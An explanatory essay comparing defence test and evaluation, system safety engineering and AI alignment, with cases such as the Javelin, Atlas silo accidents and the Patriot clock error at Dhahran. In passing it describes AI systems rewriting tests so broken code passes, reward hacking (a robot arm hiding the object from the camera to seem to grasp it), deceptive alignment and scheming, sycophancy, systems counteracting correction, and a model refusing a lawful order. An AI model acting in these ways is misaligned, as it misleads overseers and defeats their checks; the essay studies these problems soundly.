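# Defence test and evaluation, safety assurance and AI alignment: how their ideas of safety differ

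## The two traditions and their basic terms

Defence testers, safety engineers and AI alignment researchers all try to establish whether a machine can be trusted. Defence testers practise *test and evaluation*, which means measuring a system in trials and judging from the results whether it is fit for its mission. Safety engineers look for ways a system could do harm and try to design them out. Alignment researchers ask whether an AI system pursues the objectives its designers or users intend. Testing and safety engineering developed alongside each other after the Second World War, in the armed forces and a few dangerous industries. Alignment research began half a century later and had little contact with either field.

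The groups now meet often because armed forces buy AI from the companies that build it. These meetings are awkward, partly because the groups share so many terms. An officer who asks for a "validated model" may mean something quite different by it than the machine-learning engineer who supplies one.

### Testing on behalf of the buyer

The United States Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025, has two main kinds of testing. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), describes developmental testing as work that contractors and government share, to get feedback on a design before production. Only the government conducts operational testing, in which typical users try the system in conditions as close to combat as testers can arrange, and the testers judge whether it works for its mission. The law also requires live-fire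 testing, in which testers shoot at a system configured for combat, or shoot with it. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), the Air Force has traditionally completed an aircraft's developmental testing before starting operational testing. An aircraft that fails developmental testing goes back to the engineers, and one that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing.

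The Javelin anti-tank missile shows what the operational phase adds. In the 1990s, the Army made more than 50 design changes after the first operational test and argued that success in technical tests was enough assurance. The Pentagon's independent testing office wanted soldiers involved and required them to carry the missile a realistic distance before firing it. GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) records that missiles soldiers had carried then failed to leave the launch tube. The fault was in the wiring harness of an external restraining pin, which the Army redesigned.

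That office is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, or DOT&E (the name covers both the person and the staff). Congress created it in 1983, after reports that weapons buyers had conflicts of interest in overseeing tests, and that poorly performing systems were reaching the field as a result. GAO supported the bill in testimony that year, complaining that the data sheets sent to Congress left out test results and known weaknesses. The President appoints the Director, and the Senate confirms the appointment. By statute, the Director sends reports directly to the Secretary and to Congress. The test agencies of the Army, Navy and Air Force usually run the tests, while DOT&E approves their plans, observes the tests and analyses the data itself.

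The Director reports on four qualities, which the Department of Defense defines in its instruction *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024). Effectiveness is the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions, so it covers the people as well as the machine. Suitability is the degree to which the forces can put the system into field use and keep it there. Survivability is the ability of the system and its users to come through an attack and resume the mission. Lethality is the degree to which a weapon can destroy or disrupt what its target needs to function, and evaluations of lethality also cover collateral damage. Safety is one of fifteen considerations listed under suitability, along with others such as maintainability and the human interface.

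DOT&E cannot stop a weapon from going into production; its power is mostly to report. GAO examined 13 programmes in 1997 and found that the office had made testing more realistic and thorough, often over the services' objections that the extra trials were unnecessary or unaffordable. But it could not ensure that only proven systems went into full production. Reporting depends on staff to write the reports and readers who can obtain them, and since 2025 the office has lost some of both. According to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut in May 2025 from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, and staffing stood at 45 that September. The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell in a year from 265 to 173, though some left the list for ordinary reasons such as finished testing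 or cancellation.

Staff told GAO that they now covered more programmes, some outside their expertise, and that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls (*Weapon Systems Testing*, 2026). GAO reported this as a risk and identified no weapon in which it had happened. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the office removed all its public reports from its website in August 2026, and that two members of Congress wrote to demand an explanation.

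### Designing the harm out

Safety engineering developed differently across industries because their problems differed. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compares these approaches in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003). Civil aircraft designs change slowly, so manufacturers could learn from each crash by finding the cause and fixing it. Nuclear engineers, whose basic designs also change slowly, learned from experience in the same way, but they relied mainly on putting several independent barriers between a disturbance and a release of radiation. If each of three barriers fails once in a thousand demands, and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion. If all three run the same software, their failures may not be independent, because one fault could disable them all. According to Leveson, this is why the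 industry was slow to adopt computers.

Ballistic missiles fitted neither pattern. The designs were new, there was little chance to test them and the consequences of an accident were terrible. The Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966 and blamed pilots for most of the losses, but missiles had no pilots. Within eighteen months of the Atlas F fleet entering service, four of its 71 missiles blew up in their silos during operational tests.

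One Atlas missile, for example, was lost because of its silo elevator. The designers had chosen counterweights for raising a fuelled missile to fire it, and had not considered that a crew which did not fire would have to lower the missile still full of fuel. The first time a crew tried this, the drive held until the last five feet, and then the missile dropped. Each engineer on the programme had been responsible for the safety of his own part, but nobody had been responsible for how the parts worked together. Fixing the fleet would have cost so much that the Air Force retired it and hurried the next missile, Minuteman, into service.

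*System safety* came out of this experience. Its practitioners begin with the harm and work backwards to its causes, starting at the design stage. The Air Force published the first specification in 1962, and Minuteman became the first weapon whose contract required a formal safety programme. A standard for the whole department, MIL-STD-882, followed on 15 July 1969, and its first revision was the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977). Defense Secretary William Perry abolished the standard along with other military standards in 1994, and the department later brought it back in what Leveson calls a watered-down form. The current edition is the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). British regulators added a requirement for a written argument, called a safety case, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use.

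This school's most important idea for AI is that safety is a property of the whole system, including its operators and surroundings. Leveson (2013), in *An Introduction to System Safety*, gives the example of a valve. An engineer can state the valve's reliability, which is the probability that it will do what its specification requires, but calling it safe is meaningless without knowing what it is attached to. Her example of an accident in which no component failed is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe lost in 1999. The sensors in the landing legs and the software that shut down the descent engines both worked as specified, but their interaction destroyed the spacecraft.

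### Theorists first, then laboratories

Alignment research began with arguments about systems that did not exist. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which soon began studying how to give a machine far more intelligent than people goals that people could live with. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a sufficiently capable system with almost any goal would have reasons to gather resources and protect itself from interference. Most people in machine learning paid these arguments little attention.

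*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) did a good deal to change that. The paper, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, dealt with accidents in ordinary machine learning, meaning unintended harmful behaviour caused by poor design. A safety engineer would have recognised the subject. The paper used a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems, each of which a graduate student could turn into an experiment. The robot might knock over a vase because its instructions didn't mention vases, or switch off its camera because it was rewarded for seeing no mess. It might experiment with a wet mop near an electrical socket, or carry habits from an office to a factory floor, where they were dangerous. And because it could not ask its owner about every object it picked up, it had to learn from sparse supervision.

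Since then the field has moved towards the companies that build *frontier models*, general-purpose models that are among the most capable to date. Alignment researchers work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, and at government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute.

### The words they share

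A *requirement* is a written, checkable statement of what a system must or must not do. For instance, the F-22 fighter had a required sortie rate, and DOT&E insisted on high-tempo demonstrations to see whether the aircraft could reach it.

*Verification* means checking that a system meets its written requirements. A tester who weighs a radio and finds it lighter than the contract's limit has verified one of them. *Validation* means checking that the system does what its users need in the place where they will use it, as in the Javelin test with soldiers carrying the missile. Not everyone uses the terms this way. The glossary of the Department of Defense's 2024 instruction defines both only for models and simulations, where validating a model means checking how well it represents the real world. In machine learning, a model is the trained system itself, and developers "validate" it during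 training on examples held back for the purpose, so a validated model may never have left the laboratory.

The *operating envelope* is the stated set of conditions under which a system is designed and tested to work. For example, the C-17 transport aircraft can drop paratroopers, but operational tests in the 1990s showed that when several C-17s flew in close formation, the turbulence behind them could make parachutes swing, partly deflate or collapse. In 1997 the Army had not yet approved mass drops from close formation, so these drops were outside the envelope, although both the aircraft and the parachutes worked.

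A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm. At another missile silo, the hazard was a high concentration of oxygen. Managers continued a test against the safety engineer's advice, and a fire destroyed the missile. *Risk* is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. There were four explosions among 71 Atlas F missiles in a year and a half, or about one for every eighteen missiles, and each could wreck a silo. Blown fuses at a far higher rate would have been a smaller risk because a blown fuse does much less harm.

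*Assurance* is justified confidence, backed by evidence and argument, that a system has a property such as safety. Leveson retells a story from the accident investigator C. O. Miller about confidence that was not justified. After a faulty baggage door caused a DC-10 airliner to crash near Paris, an interviewer asked the head of the Federal Aviation Administration how he could still consider the door safe when the same type of door had already failed once over Ontario. He answered, "Of course it is safe, we certified it." The certificate was genuine, but he had no reason to believe it was right.

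*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system pursues the objectives its designers or users intend, and some authors also require that those objectives be good. *Misalignment* is a departure from those objectives. Suppose a programmer asks an AI system to repair a program so that it passes its automatic tests. An aligned system repairs the program, while a misaligned one may rewrite the tests so that the broken program passes, which can take just as much skill. Misalignment differs from incompetence, because a system that tries to repair the program and fails has the right objective but too little ability. An observer can find it hard to tell the two apart. Authors disagree about whether alignment is a kind of safety.

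### A system for a mission and a model for everything

Most disagreements between the two traditions come from a difference in what they examine and for whom. An operational tester judges a particular system, such as a missile, in the form the factory will produce and with the soldiers who will carry it. The system has a stated mission, which the department uses to set requirements and the testers use to design scenarios. The tester works for the buyer, who needs the result to make a decision, usually whether to begin full production. In the Air Force's traditional scheme, testing and development end once a system has shown that it can perform all its intended missions and the service declares it fully operational.

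An alignment researcher typically studies a model that drafts letters, writes software and answers medical questions for customers its builder has never met. Nobody can write a complete list of requirements for such a model, or define an operating envelope that its users will respect. The researcher often wants to learn about models in general, including ones that do not exist yet, whereas a tester who has found the fault in the Javelin's harness is not trying to learn about missiles in general. A result about a current model is therefore useful to the researcher mainly as evidence about later ones.

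Alignment researchers also very often work for the company that builds the model. They can retrain it, inspect its internal workings, or build a deliberately misaligned copy to test whether a detection method catches it. Few defence testers have comparable access to a contractor's product. But this arrangement resembles the one Congress legislated against in 1983, when the people responsible for getting weapons built were overseeing the tests. Outside evaluators and government institutes provide some independence, but none has the statutory position of DOT&E, whose recent history shows that even this position does not guarantee independence.

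The contrast is less sharp now that defence ministries can buy access to frontier models, which other organisations build for general use. Testers can partly return to their usual approach by assessing such a model against a specific mission, such as summarising maintenance logs. However, those tests do not examine the model's other abilities. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) deals mainly with machine-learning components inside larger systems and leaves the particular problems of generative AI to later editions.

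Some people have tried to translate between the groups. In 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, began a series called *Key Concepts in AI Safety* with an overview by Tim Rudner and Helen Toner for readers in government. They sorted the field's problems under robustness, assurance and specification, headings that DeepMind researchers had used in 2018. A defence tester would have little trouble with robustness, which means that a system stays within safe limits in unfamiliar conditions. Assurance is harder to translate because in the CSET scheme it concerns whether human operators can analyse and understand the system, whereas a safety engineer would count this as one source of evidence among several.

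The Department of Defense guidebook has also borrowed a term from alignment research, *reward hacking*, which describes what the cleaning robot does when it switches off its camera. The guidebook applies the term to a model that exploits flaws in its training setup to earn high rewards and then "is not effective in actual operations". An alignment researcher would accept most of this definition but worry about the last part, because a model can learn the wrong lesson from its rewards and still be very effective in operations at doing something nobody asked for.

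## Whether alignment is a kind of safety

AI researchers often treat "safety" and "alignment" as near-synonyms. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf (2023) argued that they are different, and that a company that confuses them can give people a false sense of safety. She wrote the paper for the security company Trail of Bits in March 2023 and posted it on a preprint server in June 2026.

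### Khlaaf's argument

Khlaaf begins with a common definition of value alignment, which requires designers to assure that an AI system's goals and behaviour match human values for as long as it operates. She compares this with a system requirement in engineering, which expresses what stakeholders need or intend. She concludes that alignment is one type of system requirement, because needs and intentions are subjective human values.

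In Khlaaf's field, safety means preventing a system from affecting its surroundings in an undesirable or harmful way. Engineers look for the harm a system could do while meeting its specification, and add functions that make that harm rarer or less severe. A system can meet its stakeholders' intent perfectly and still hurt people, so meeting intent cannot be the measure of safety. Khlaaf goes further and denies that alignment is a subset of safety.

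Her example is a self-driving car. One of its system requirements is to get into the appropriate lane for an approaching turn. A car that swerves across two lanes of fast traffic to get there has met this requirement. An engineer who asks what harm this could cause will think of a collision and add a safety requirement that the car must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to speed up, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. This is a gentle limit, since a driver doing 100 kilometres an hour would need about fourteen seconds to stop at that rate. The safety requirement protects other people on the road, whom the car's owner may never have thought about, and does nothing to help the car reach its turn.

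### The charge of "safety revisionism"

Two years later Khlaaf applied the argument to military AI in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), written with Sarah Myers West, a colleague at the AI Now Institute. They accuse AI laboratories and "AI safety" organisations of *safety revisionism*, by which they mean keeping the established words of safety engineering while replacing the methods behind them with vaguer ones.

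Khlaaf and Myers West worry that a defence duty holder, the person responsible for managing a risk, may learn that a model has passed "safety" evaluations and assume that someone has analysed its hazards in the setting where troops will use it. The evaluations may have measured only the model's general abilities and tendencies. They contrast this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular airworthiness requirements rather than certifying a generic vehicle.

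Khlaaf and Myers West also think the new usage has given safety a bad name. Vice President JD Vance said that building things such as reliable power plants would win the AI future, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not. Khlaaf and Myers West reply that power plants are reliable because of safety engineering.

Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint about loose terms is well founded, and a gap in defence practice makes it more pressing. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems, excludes generative AI until procedures for testing it mature. A programme office that buys a language model therefore can't take a settled test method from the manual, and may well borrow the seller's vocabulary. The practical damage is harder to establish. Khlaaf and Myers West point to Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that was meant to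 create a framework for evaluating such models and chose to test general capabilities. This is evidence that the laboratories' approach has spread to the Pentagon, but their claim that loose terms can lead officials to approve unsafe systems is still a prediction.

### Testing the premises

Whether alignment is a kind of safety depends on how broadly "alignment" is defined. *Off Target* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, uses a narrow definition that concerns only intended objectives, and notes that other authors also consider the ethics of a system's effects on society. Under the narrow definition, Khlaaf is clearly right that alignment does not make a system safe, because a model that does what a poisoner asks is aligned with its user. But the definition she quotes refers to human values, and most people's values include not harming strangers.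 Under that definition, a car that forces other drivers off the road is not aligned, and obeying the rule about lane boundaries is part of being aligned.

Khlaaf answers that even if designers specify good values, a system that meets a well-intentioned specification will still cause harm that nobody foresaw, so its builders still need risk assessments and additional oversight. This is true, but it only shows that alignment is not enough for safety. Alignment could still be part of safety, just as safety engineers inspect a car's brakes even though brakes alone don't make the car safe.

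Khlaaf's comparison with requirements is also incomplete. An engineer can read a requirement and check whether a system meets it, but alignment researchers worry mainly about the part of an intention that nobody managed to write down or that the system failed to learn. That part is fairly small in conventional software because programmers write the rules the software follows, whereas a neural network learns its rules from data. Khlaaf acknowledges this when she writes that the design of a machine-learning model "determines only how it learns, but not what it will learn". She is explaining why methods for assuring ordinary software transfer poorly to AI, but an alignment researcher would give the same reason for having a separate field.

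The main reply to Khlaaf follows from her own remark. If a system can learn an objective that nobody wrote down, that objective is a possible source of harm, and finding sources of harm is a safety engineer's job. She says that safety covers harm due to the intent itself and harm due to failures in the attempt to meet it, and a learned objective that differs from the intended one is a failure in the attempt.

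Part of the dispute comes from the word "intent". In the 2023 paper it means what stakeholders want from a system. In the 2025 paper it sometimes means a purpose that alignment researchers ascribe to the system itself, and Khlaaf and Myers West consider such claims speculative. The reply does not depend on those claims, because an engineer can treat a learned objective as a regular pattern in the system's behaviour without supposing that the system wants anything.

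The reply is stronger for autonomous weapons. A soldier's motives for aiming a rifle are a matter for training and discipline, and nobody lists them among the rifle's hazards. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that when a system acts without human control, responsibility for safety moves from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. They now have to ask what the machine will try to do, as others once asked about the soldier.

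### Misalignment as a hazard

Some assurance researchers already treat misalignment in this way. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe goal misspecification as a well-established hazard. They work at the University of York and have no special loyalty to the laboratories, whose safety cases they criticise for much of the paper.

Their worked example is a safety argument with the top-level claim that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Under this claim they consider two hazardous events. One is the model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is *deceptive alignment*, in which a model appears to share its developers' objectives while covertly pursuing a different one. For each event they set out controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, and the evidence for them.

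As in safety engineering, the developer eliminates a hazard if possible, reduces the risk if not, and documents what remains so that someone can decide whether to accept it. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on a training method that reduced the risk of scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. They treat the training as a risk-reduction measure and say the scheming it fails to prevent may be a residual risk that the developer accepts. Such measures can also create new risks, which the developer must then decide whether to accept. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes harmful output less likely, but it can also make the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear.

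Feakins and colleagues leave open when misalignment counts as a hazardous event and who decides. They ask whether a misspecified goal qualifies once it could do billions of dollars of damage, once someone could reasonably foresee a certain number of deaths, or only when a superintelligent system is scheming. Their illustrative example shows that an engineer can put misalignment into an ordinary hazard analysis without changing what "hazard" means, but it does not prove that anyone could gather enough evidence to support the top-level claim.

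### How misalignment differs from unreliability

A wrongly learned objective could be classed as a systematic failure, a term safety engineers already had. Khlaaf explains that hardware parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, while software failures are *systematic*, meaning they have causes in the design and only a change to the design removes them. CNAS gives three reasons for treating wrongly learned objectives separately from ordinary unreliability.

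The most distinctive reason is that making a system more capable helps if it is merely bad at its job, but may do more damage if it has learned the wrong objective. CNAS gives the example of a targeting system that has learned to target the wrong things. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an air force trains a system to find mobile missile launchers, and in every training picture the launchers are the only long vehicles under camouflage nets. The system learns to find long vehicles under nets. A relief agency then parks 100 food lorries under nets. A version of the system that spots 60 per cent of such vehicles marks 60 lorries for attack, and an improved version that spots 95 per cent marks 95. If the system had learned the right objective, the same improvement would have found 35 more launchers in every hundred and left the lorries alone.

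CNAS also argues that misalignment can go unnoticed during development, because a wrong objective may happen to produce the right behaviour under test conditions. Errors from misalignment are also more likely to compound, because an unreliable system may recover from a mistake, while a misaligned one may keep taking steps towards the wrong end and counteract attempts to correct it.

All three are differences of degree. Ordinary faults can survive testing too. In 1991 a software error in the timing system of a Patriot missile battery let an incoming Scud through, and 28 American soldiers died. Greater capability also does not always make misalignment worse. CNAS reports that after releasing models with a pronounced tendency to cheat on their rewards, OpenAI and Anthropic released more capable models that misbehaved less. The distinction matters most when a developer chooses a remedy, because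 a developer who mistakes misalignment for incompetence will try to make the system better at the behaviour that needs correcting.

### Four cases in both vocabularies

A guided bomb can hit the building its crew aimed at, as its specification requires, and kill a family next door. Khlaaf treats this as a central safety case because the harm comes from the bomb's intended function. In the narrow sense of alignment, nothing has gone wrong. The bomb could be called misaligned only if alignment includes the ethics of a system's effects. American testers do not clearly treat these deaths as a safety matter either. The Department of Defense's manual, when explaining system safety for AI-enabled systems, mentions unnecessary harm to "users, equipment, or other systems" but not to civilians, although evaluations of lethality do cover collateral damage.

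Suppose a drone's altimeter reads fifty metres too high and the drone flies into a hillside. Khlaaf adopts a standard set of terms in which an *error* is a mistaken state or human action, a *fault* is the form the error takes in the software, and a *failure* is the system's inability to do its job within specified limits. If a technician calibrated the altimeter wrongly, that mistake is the error, the wrong offset stored in the drone's software is the fault, and the crash is the failure. A safety engineer would study all three. An alignment researcher would find little of interest, because the drone pursued the intended objective with false information, and a more capable drone might have checked the altimeter against a map and climbed.

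The two kinds of failure can look the same from the outside. In 2003, Patriot systems shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied service members. CNAS counts this as a reliability problem. That label makes sense for conventional software, because engineers can trace its rules. If a neural network had made the same mistakes, investigators would have had a harder time telling whether it had misread the aircraft or learned the wrong concept of a target.

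CNAS describes an agent that learned an unintended but harmless goal. Researchers trained it to reach a coin in a series of obstacle courses, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to go right. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and still went right. The agent was misaligned, although it went right very reliably. It endangered nobody, so a safety engineer would have no hazard to record. Khlaaf's separation of alignment from safety works well here, but only while the agent stays in its game. A warehouse robot that behaved the same way could run people over. As with Leveson's valve, whether the behaviour is safe depends on the surroundings, which is also why Feakins and colleagues find it hard to say when misalignment becomes a hazard.

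The hardest case is a model that refuses a lawful order. Suppose a staff officer tells a model to help plan a strike that military lawyers have approved, and the model refuses because its developer trained it not to assist with violence. The model is aligned with the developer's intent but not the officer's. An operational tester would record that it did not perform its mission. Whether the refusal is unsafe depends on the circumstances. It may lead to deaths if the target was a missile launcher about to fire, or prevent them if the officer had the wrong coordinates.

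Such conflicts are likely because, as CNAS observes, developers have often trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless, while military work routinely involves withholding information, deceiving an enemy and using force. CNAS attributes the dispute between Anthropic and the department in early 2026 partly to disagreement over how to handle reliability and alignment. Khlaaf's idea that alignment is a kind of requirement is most convincing here, because the developer and the officer disagree about what the model is required to do.

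The cases suggest that alignment is not a kind of safety, nor safety a kind of alignment. They overlap when a system could hurt someone by departing from what people intended. Khlaaf is right that a laboratory which reports only on alignment will miss cases like that of the family next door. Safety engineers who leave alignment to the people writing requirements will also miss some problems, as in the case of the lorries.

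### Words with two meanings

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, as quoted by CNAS, says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". CNAS points out that the strategy never defines alignment. A lexicon of AI terms from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office does define it, for generative AI, as a measure of whether what a model does and produces reflects people's preferences or values. The office took this definition from a list of keywords for BIG-bench, a collection of language-model tests that Google researchers created. If the strategy uses the word in this sense, it accepts models whose answers do not quite match people's preferences. The strategy is considerably more alarming if it uses the word as CNAS does, because it then accepts military systems that pursue objectives their commanders did not intend.

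Other shared words cause similar trouble. The definitions below are condensed, and in several cases both meanings are in use inside the Pentagon.

| Word | One meaning | Another meaning | Where to find them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Keeping a system from harming people, the environment or assets | Steering an AI system towards human goals and values | Khlaaf |
| Capability | Ability to carry out a specified course of action under set requirements | Whatever a model is able to do, including things nobody asked for | Khlaaf and Myers West |
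| Validation | Judging whether a system meets an operational need in realistic conditions | Scoring a model during its development on a validation dataset | Department of Defense |
| Robustness | Withstanding changed inputs and hostile attacks | Answering more equitably across all classes, including rare ones | Chief Digital and AI Office |
| Red team | A group that stages an attack to see whether defenders detect and respond to it | A group that probes a model for harmful outputs so that its developer can change it | Khlaaf |
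| Control | A human operator's continuous direction of a machine | Measures to detect and contain a model that works against its operators | Department of Defense; CNAS |
| Emergent behaviour | Unprogrammed behaviour that arises as a system's components interact | Unexpected output on tasks for which nobody specifically trained the model | Department of Defense; Chief Digital and AI Office |
| Alignment | Pursuing the objectives that people intended | Representing human preferences or values | CNAS; Chief Digital and AI Office |

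## Requirements, specifications and learned goals

A tester can judge a machine only against some idea of what it should do. Defence engineers write that idea down before they build anything. AI developers write some of it down too, but they also train their systems towards goals that nobody has fully described.

### From a mission to a test

Suppose a navy wants to find mines in a harbour without risking divers. Engineers turn this need into requirements, such as that an underwater vehicle must find nine in ten mines of certain types and survey a square kilometre in six hours. A *concept of operations* describes who will use the vehicle, where and how. For example, two sailors launch it from a small boat at night, and it surfaces every hour to report. The operating envelope sets limits on water depth and current strength.

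The testers base their whole plan on these documents. They lay dummy mines of the listed types at the stated depths and give the vehicle to two sailors in a small boat at night. If the envelope leaves out the current and the vehicle gets lost in a strong tide, nobody can say whether the vehicle failed or the sailors misused it.

In theory, good requirements let a company that has never met the users build an acceptable system, and let a separate organisation design the tests. According to the Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems, engineers can write such requirements for hardware, power and communications but often not for autonomous behaviour. Requirements for behaviour are often too broad or too narrow, incomplete, inconsistent, subjective or impossible to test. The guidebook calls effective testing "nearly impossible" when the requirements and the concept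 of operations are poor.

The Pentagon had trouble defining requirements long before it had autonomous weapons. GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems*, from the early 1990s, describes this as a recurring problem. As an example of the results, it cites an upgrade to the command centre inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, which GAO expected to be eight years late.

Autonomy makes the problem worse because a human crew fills in what the documents leave out. Sailors surveying a harbour will keep clear of a ferry even if the concept of operations doesn't mention ferries, but the designer of an autonomous vehicle needs to know about them. The right behaviour can also depend on the situation. For example, surfacing to report is sensible in an empty harbour but dangerous underneath a ferry. A complete set of requirements would therefore have to list the actions the vehicle can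 take and the circumstances in which each is correct. But the navy wanted an autonomous vehicle so that it could make these choices in circumstances nobody had foreseen.

### An arm that must touch nothing

In the guidebook's example, engineers want a robot arm to pick up a tool without hitting anything else in its workspace. They might write that the arm shall not contact objects and shall grasp the tool. The tool is an object, so no arm can meet both requirements, though an arm that never moves would meet the first.

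The engineers could instead list the objects the arm must avoid. This removes the contradiction, and a tester can check the arm by putting each listed object in its way. But no list can include everything that might turn up on a workbench. If the list includes only clamps, cables and a parts tray, and a technician reaches in for a dropped screw, the arm can hit the technician's hand and still meet every requirement.

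Engineers who know little about autonomy may try to close such gaps by adding detail until they have prescribed all of the arm's behaviour and left the autonomy designer nothing to design. Or they may remove the behavioural requirements as untestable or too vague, keeping only a general statement that the arm should fetch tools and avoid objects. That statement doesn't specify how close the arm may come to an object, or what it should do if it can't reach the tool.

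The guidebook recommends stating what the system should achieve and leaving the method open, unless the method matters in itself. It also recommends specifying which decisions the machine will make, using measurable goals where possible and recording assumptions. It advises that people with experience of testing autonomous behaviour help write the requirements, and that engineers check storyboards of the task with the system's future users.

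Following this advice, the engineers might require the arm to pick up the named tool within 30 seconds in at least 95 of 100 trials, never press on anything else with more than a stated force, and stop and signal if it finds no clear path. They might add a note that its sensors cannot detect clear glass. The numbers are illustrative, but a tester could check each requirement, and the force limit protects the technician's hand even though the requirements don't mention hands. The tester can still try only some of the possible arrangements of objects, and someone still has to recognise that clear glass is a problem.

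### An arm that only seemed to grasp

Alignment researchers discuss a different robot arm, whose designers gave it no written description of its task. Some goals are easier to recognise than to describe. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) explains a method, developed with DeepMind, for inferring such goals from people's judgements. A person watches two short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. The software fits a *reward function*, a formula that scores behaviour, to these choices and trains the system to score highly. It then shows the person more pairs of clips, mainly those where its prediction of the better clip is least certain.

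A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices, which took a person less than an hour. For comparison, the researchers spent two hours writing a reward function by hand. It multiplied the robot's backward roll by a factor that increased with its height and two other measurements. This function also produced a backflip, though a less elegant one.

The method went wrong when the task was to grasp an object. The arm learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

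With human judgement in place of a written requirement, the loophole was in the camera's view instead of the text. A careful reader might have noticed that a list of objects left out hands, but the researchers had no text to check, and the weakness emerged through the arm's training. A defence tester would probably have exposed the trick quickly by having the arm carry the object across the room, but only if the tester knew that the camera was unreliable for this purpose, which the evaluators evidently did not.

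### The Patriot at Dhahran

Engineers can also write a good requirement for conditions that later change. One example is the Patriot battery that failed to stop a Scud missile at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, on 25 February 1991. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the designers expected the system to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2, and to operate for only a few hours in one place to avoid detection. In the Gulf War it usually operated from a permanent position, against Scuds flying at about Mach 5. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived.

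After a Patriot radar detects a missile, the computer predicts where the missile will be next. The radar then processes signals only from a region around that position, called the *range gate*. The prediction depends on the missile's velocity and on the time. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has endlessly many digits, as one third does in decimal, but the computer's registers held only 24 bits. Robert Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), calculated that cutting off the remaining digits made the number too small by 2⁻²⁰ of its true value, or about one part in a million.

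The error grew with the count:

- 100 hours is 3,600,000 tenths of a second.
- Each tenth was short by 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ seconds, or about 0.0000000954 seconds.
- The total error was 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954, or about 0.34 seconds.

GAO calculated how far this moved the range gate from the missile:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
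| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances imply a missile travelling at about 2,000 metres per second. GAO elsewhere gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the final shift closer to 575 metres. The difference hardly matters, because the Patriot lost its target after about 20 hours, when the gate had shifted by half.

A slightly slow clock should not have caused this, because the prediction depends on the time between two radar pulses, and an error of one part in a million over so short an interval is negligible. Skeel found that the cause was an earlier, incomplete improvement to the software. When the Army adapted the 20-year-old program for ballistic missiles, programmers added a more accurate way of converting the time but did not use it in all of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The computer therefore subtracted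 a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the whole accumulated error remained.

On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing a shift of 20 per cent after eight hours. At that rate, it would reach 50 per cent after 20 hours. Officials did not use the data to work out this limit because they assumed that other crews weren't running their batteries for so long. They released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that meant. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud struck the soldiers' barracks.

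Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, so an accurate clock might not have saved the soldiers. Still, the Army could have calculated the battery's operating limit from data it already had, and the crew never received that number.

### Specification gaming as a validation failure

*Specification gaming* means satisfying the letter of an objective in a way its author did not intend. It is called reward hacking when the objective is a training reward. In engineering terms, the grasping arm passed verification but failed validation. It produced clips that evaluators preferred, as its training required, but it did not hold the object, as its users needed it to.

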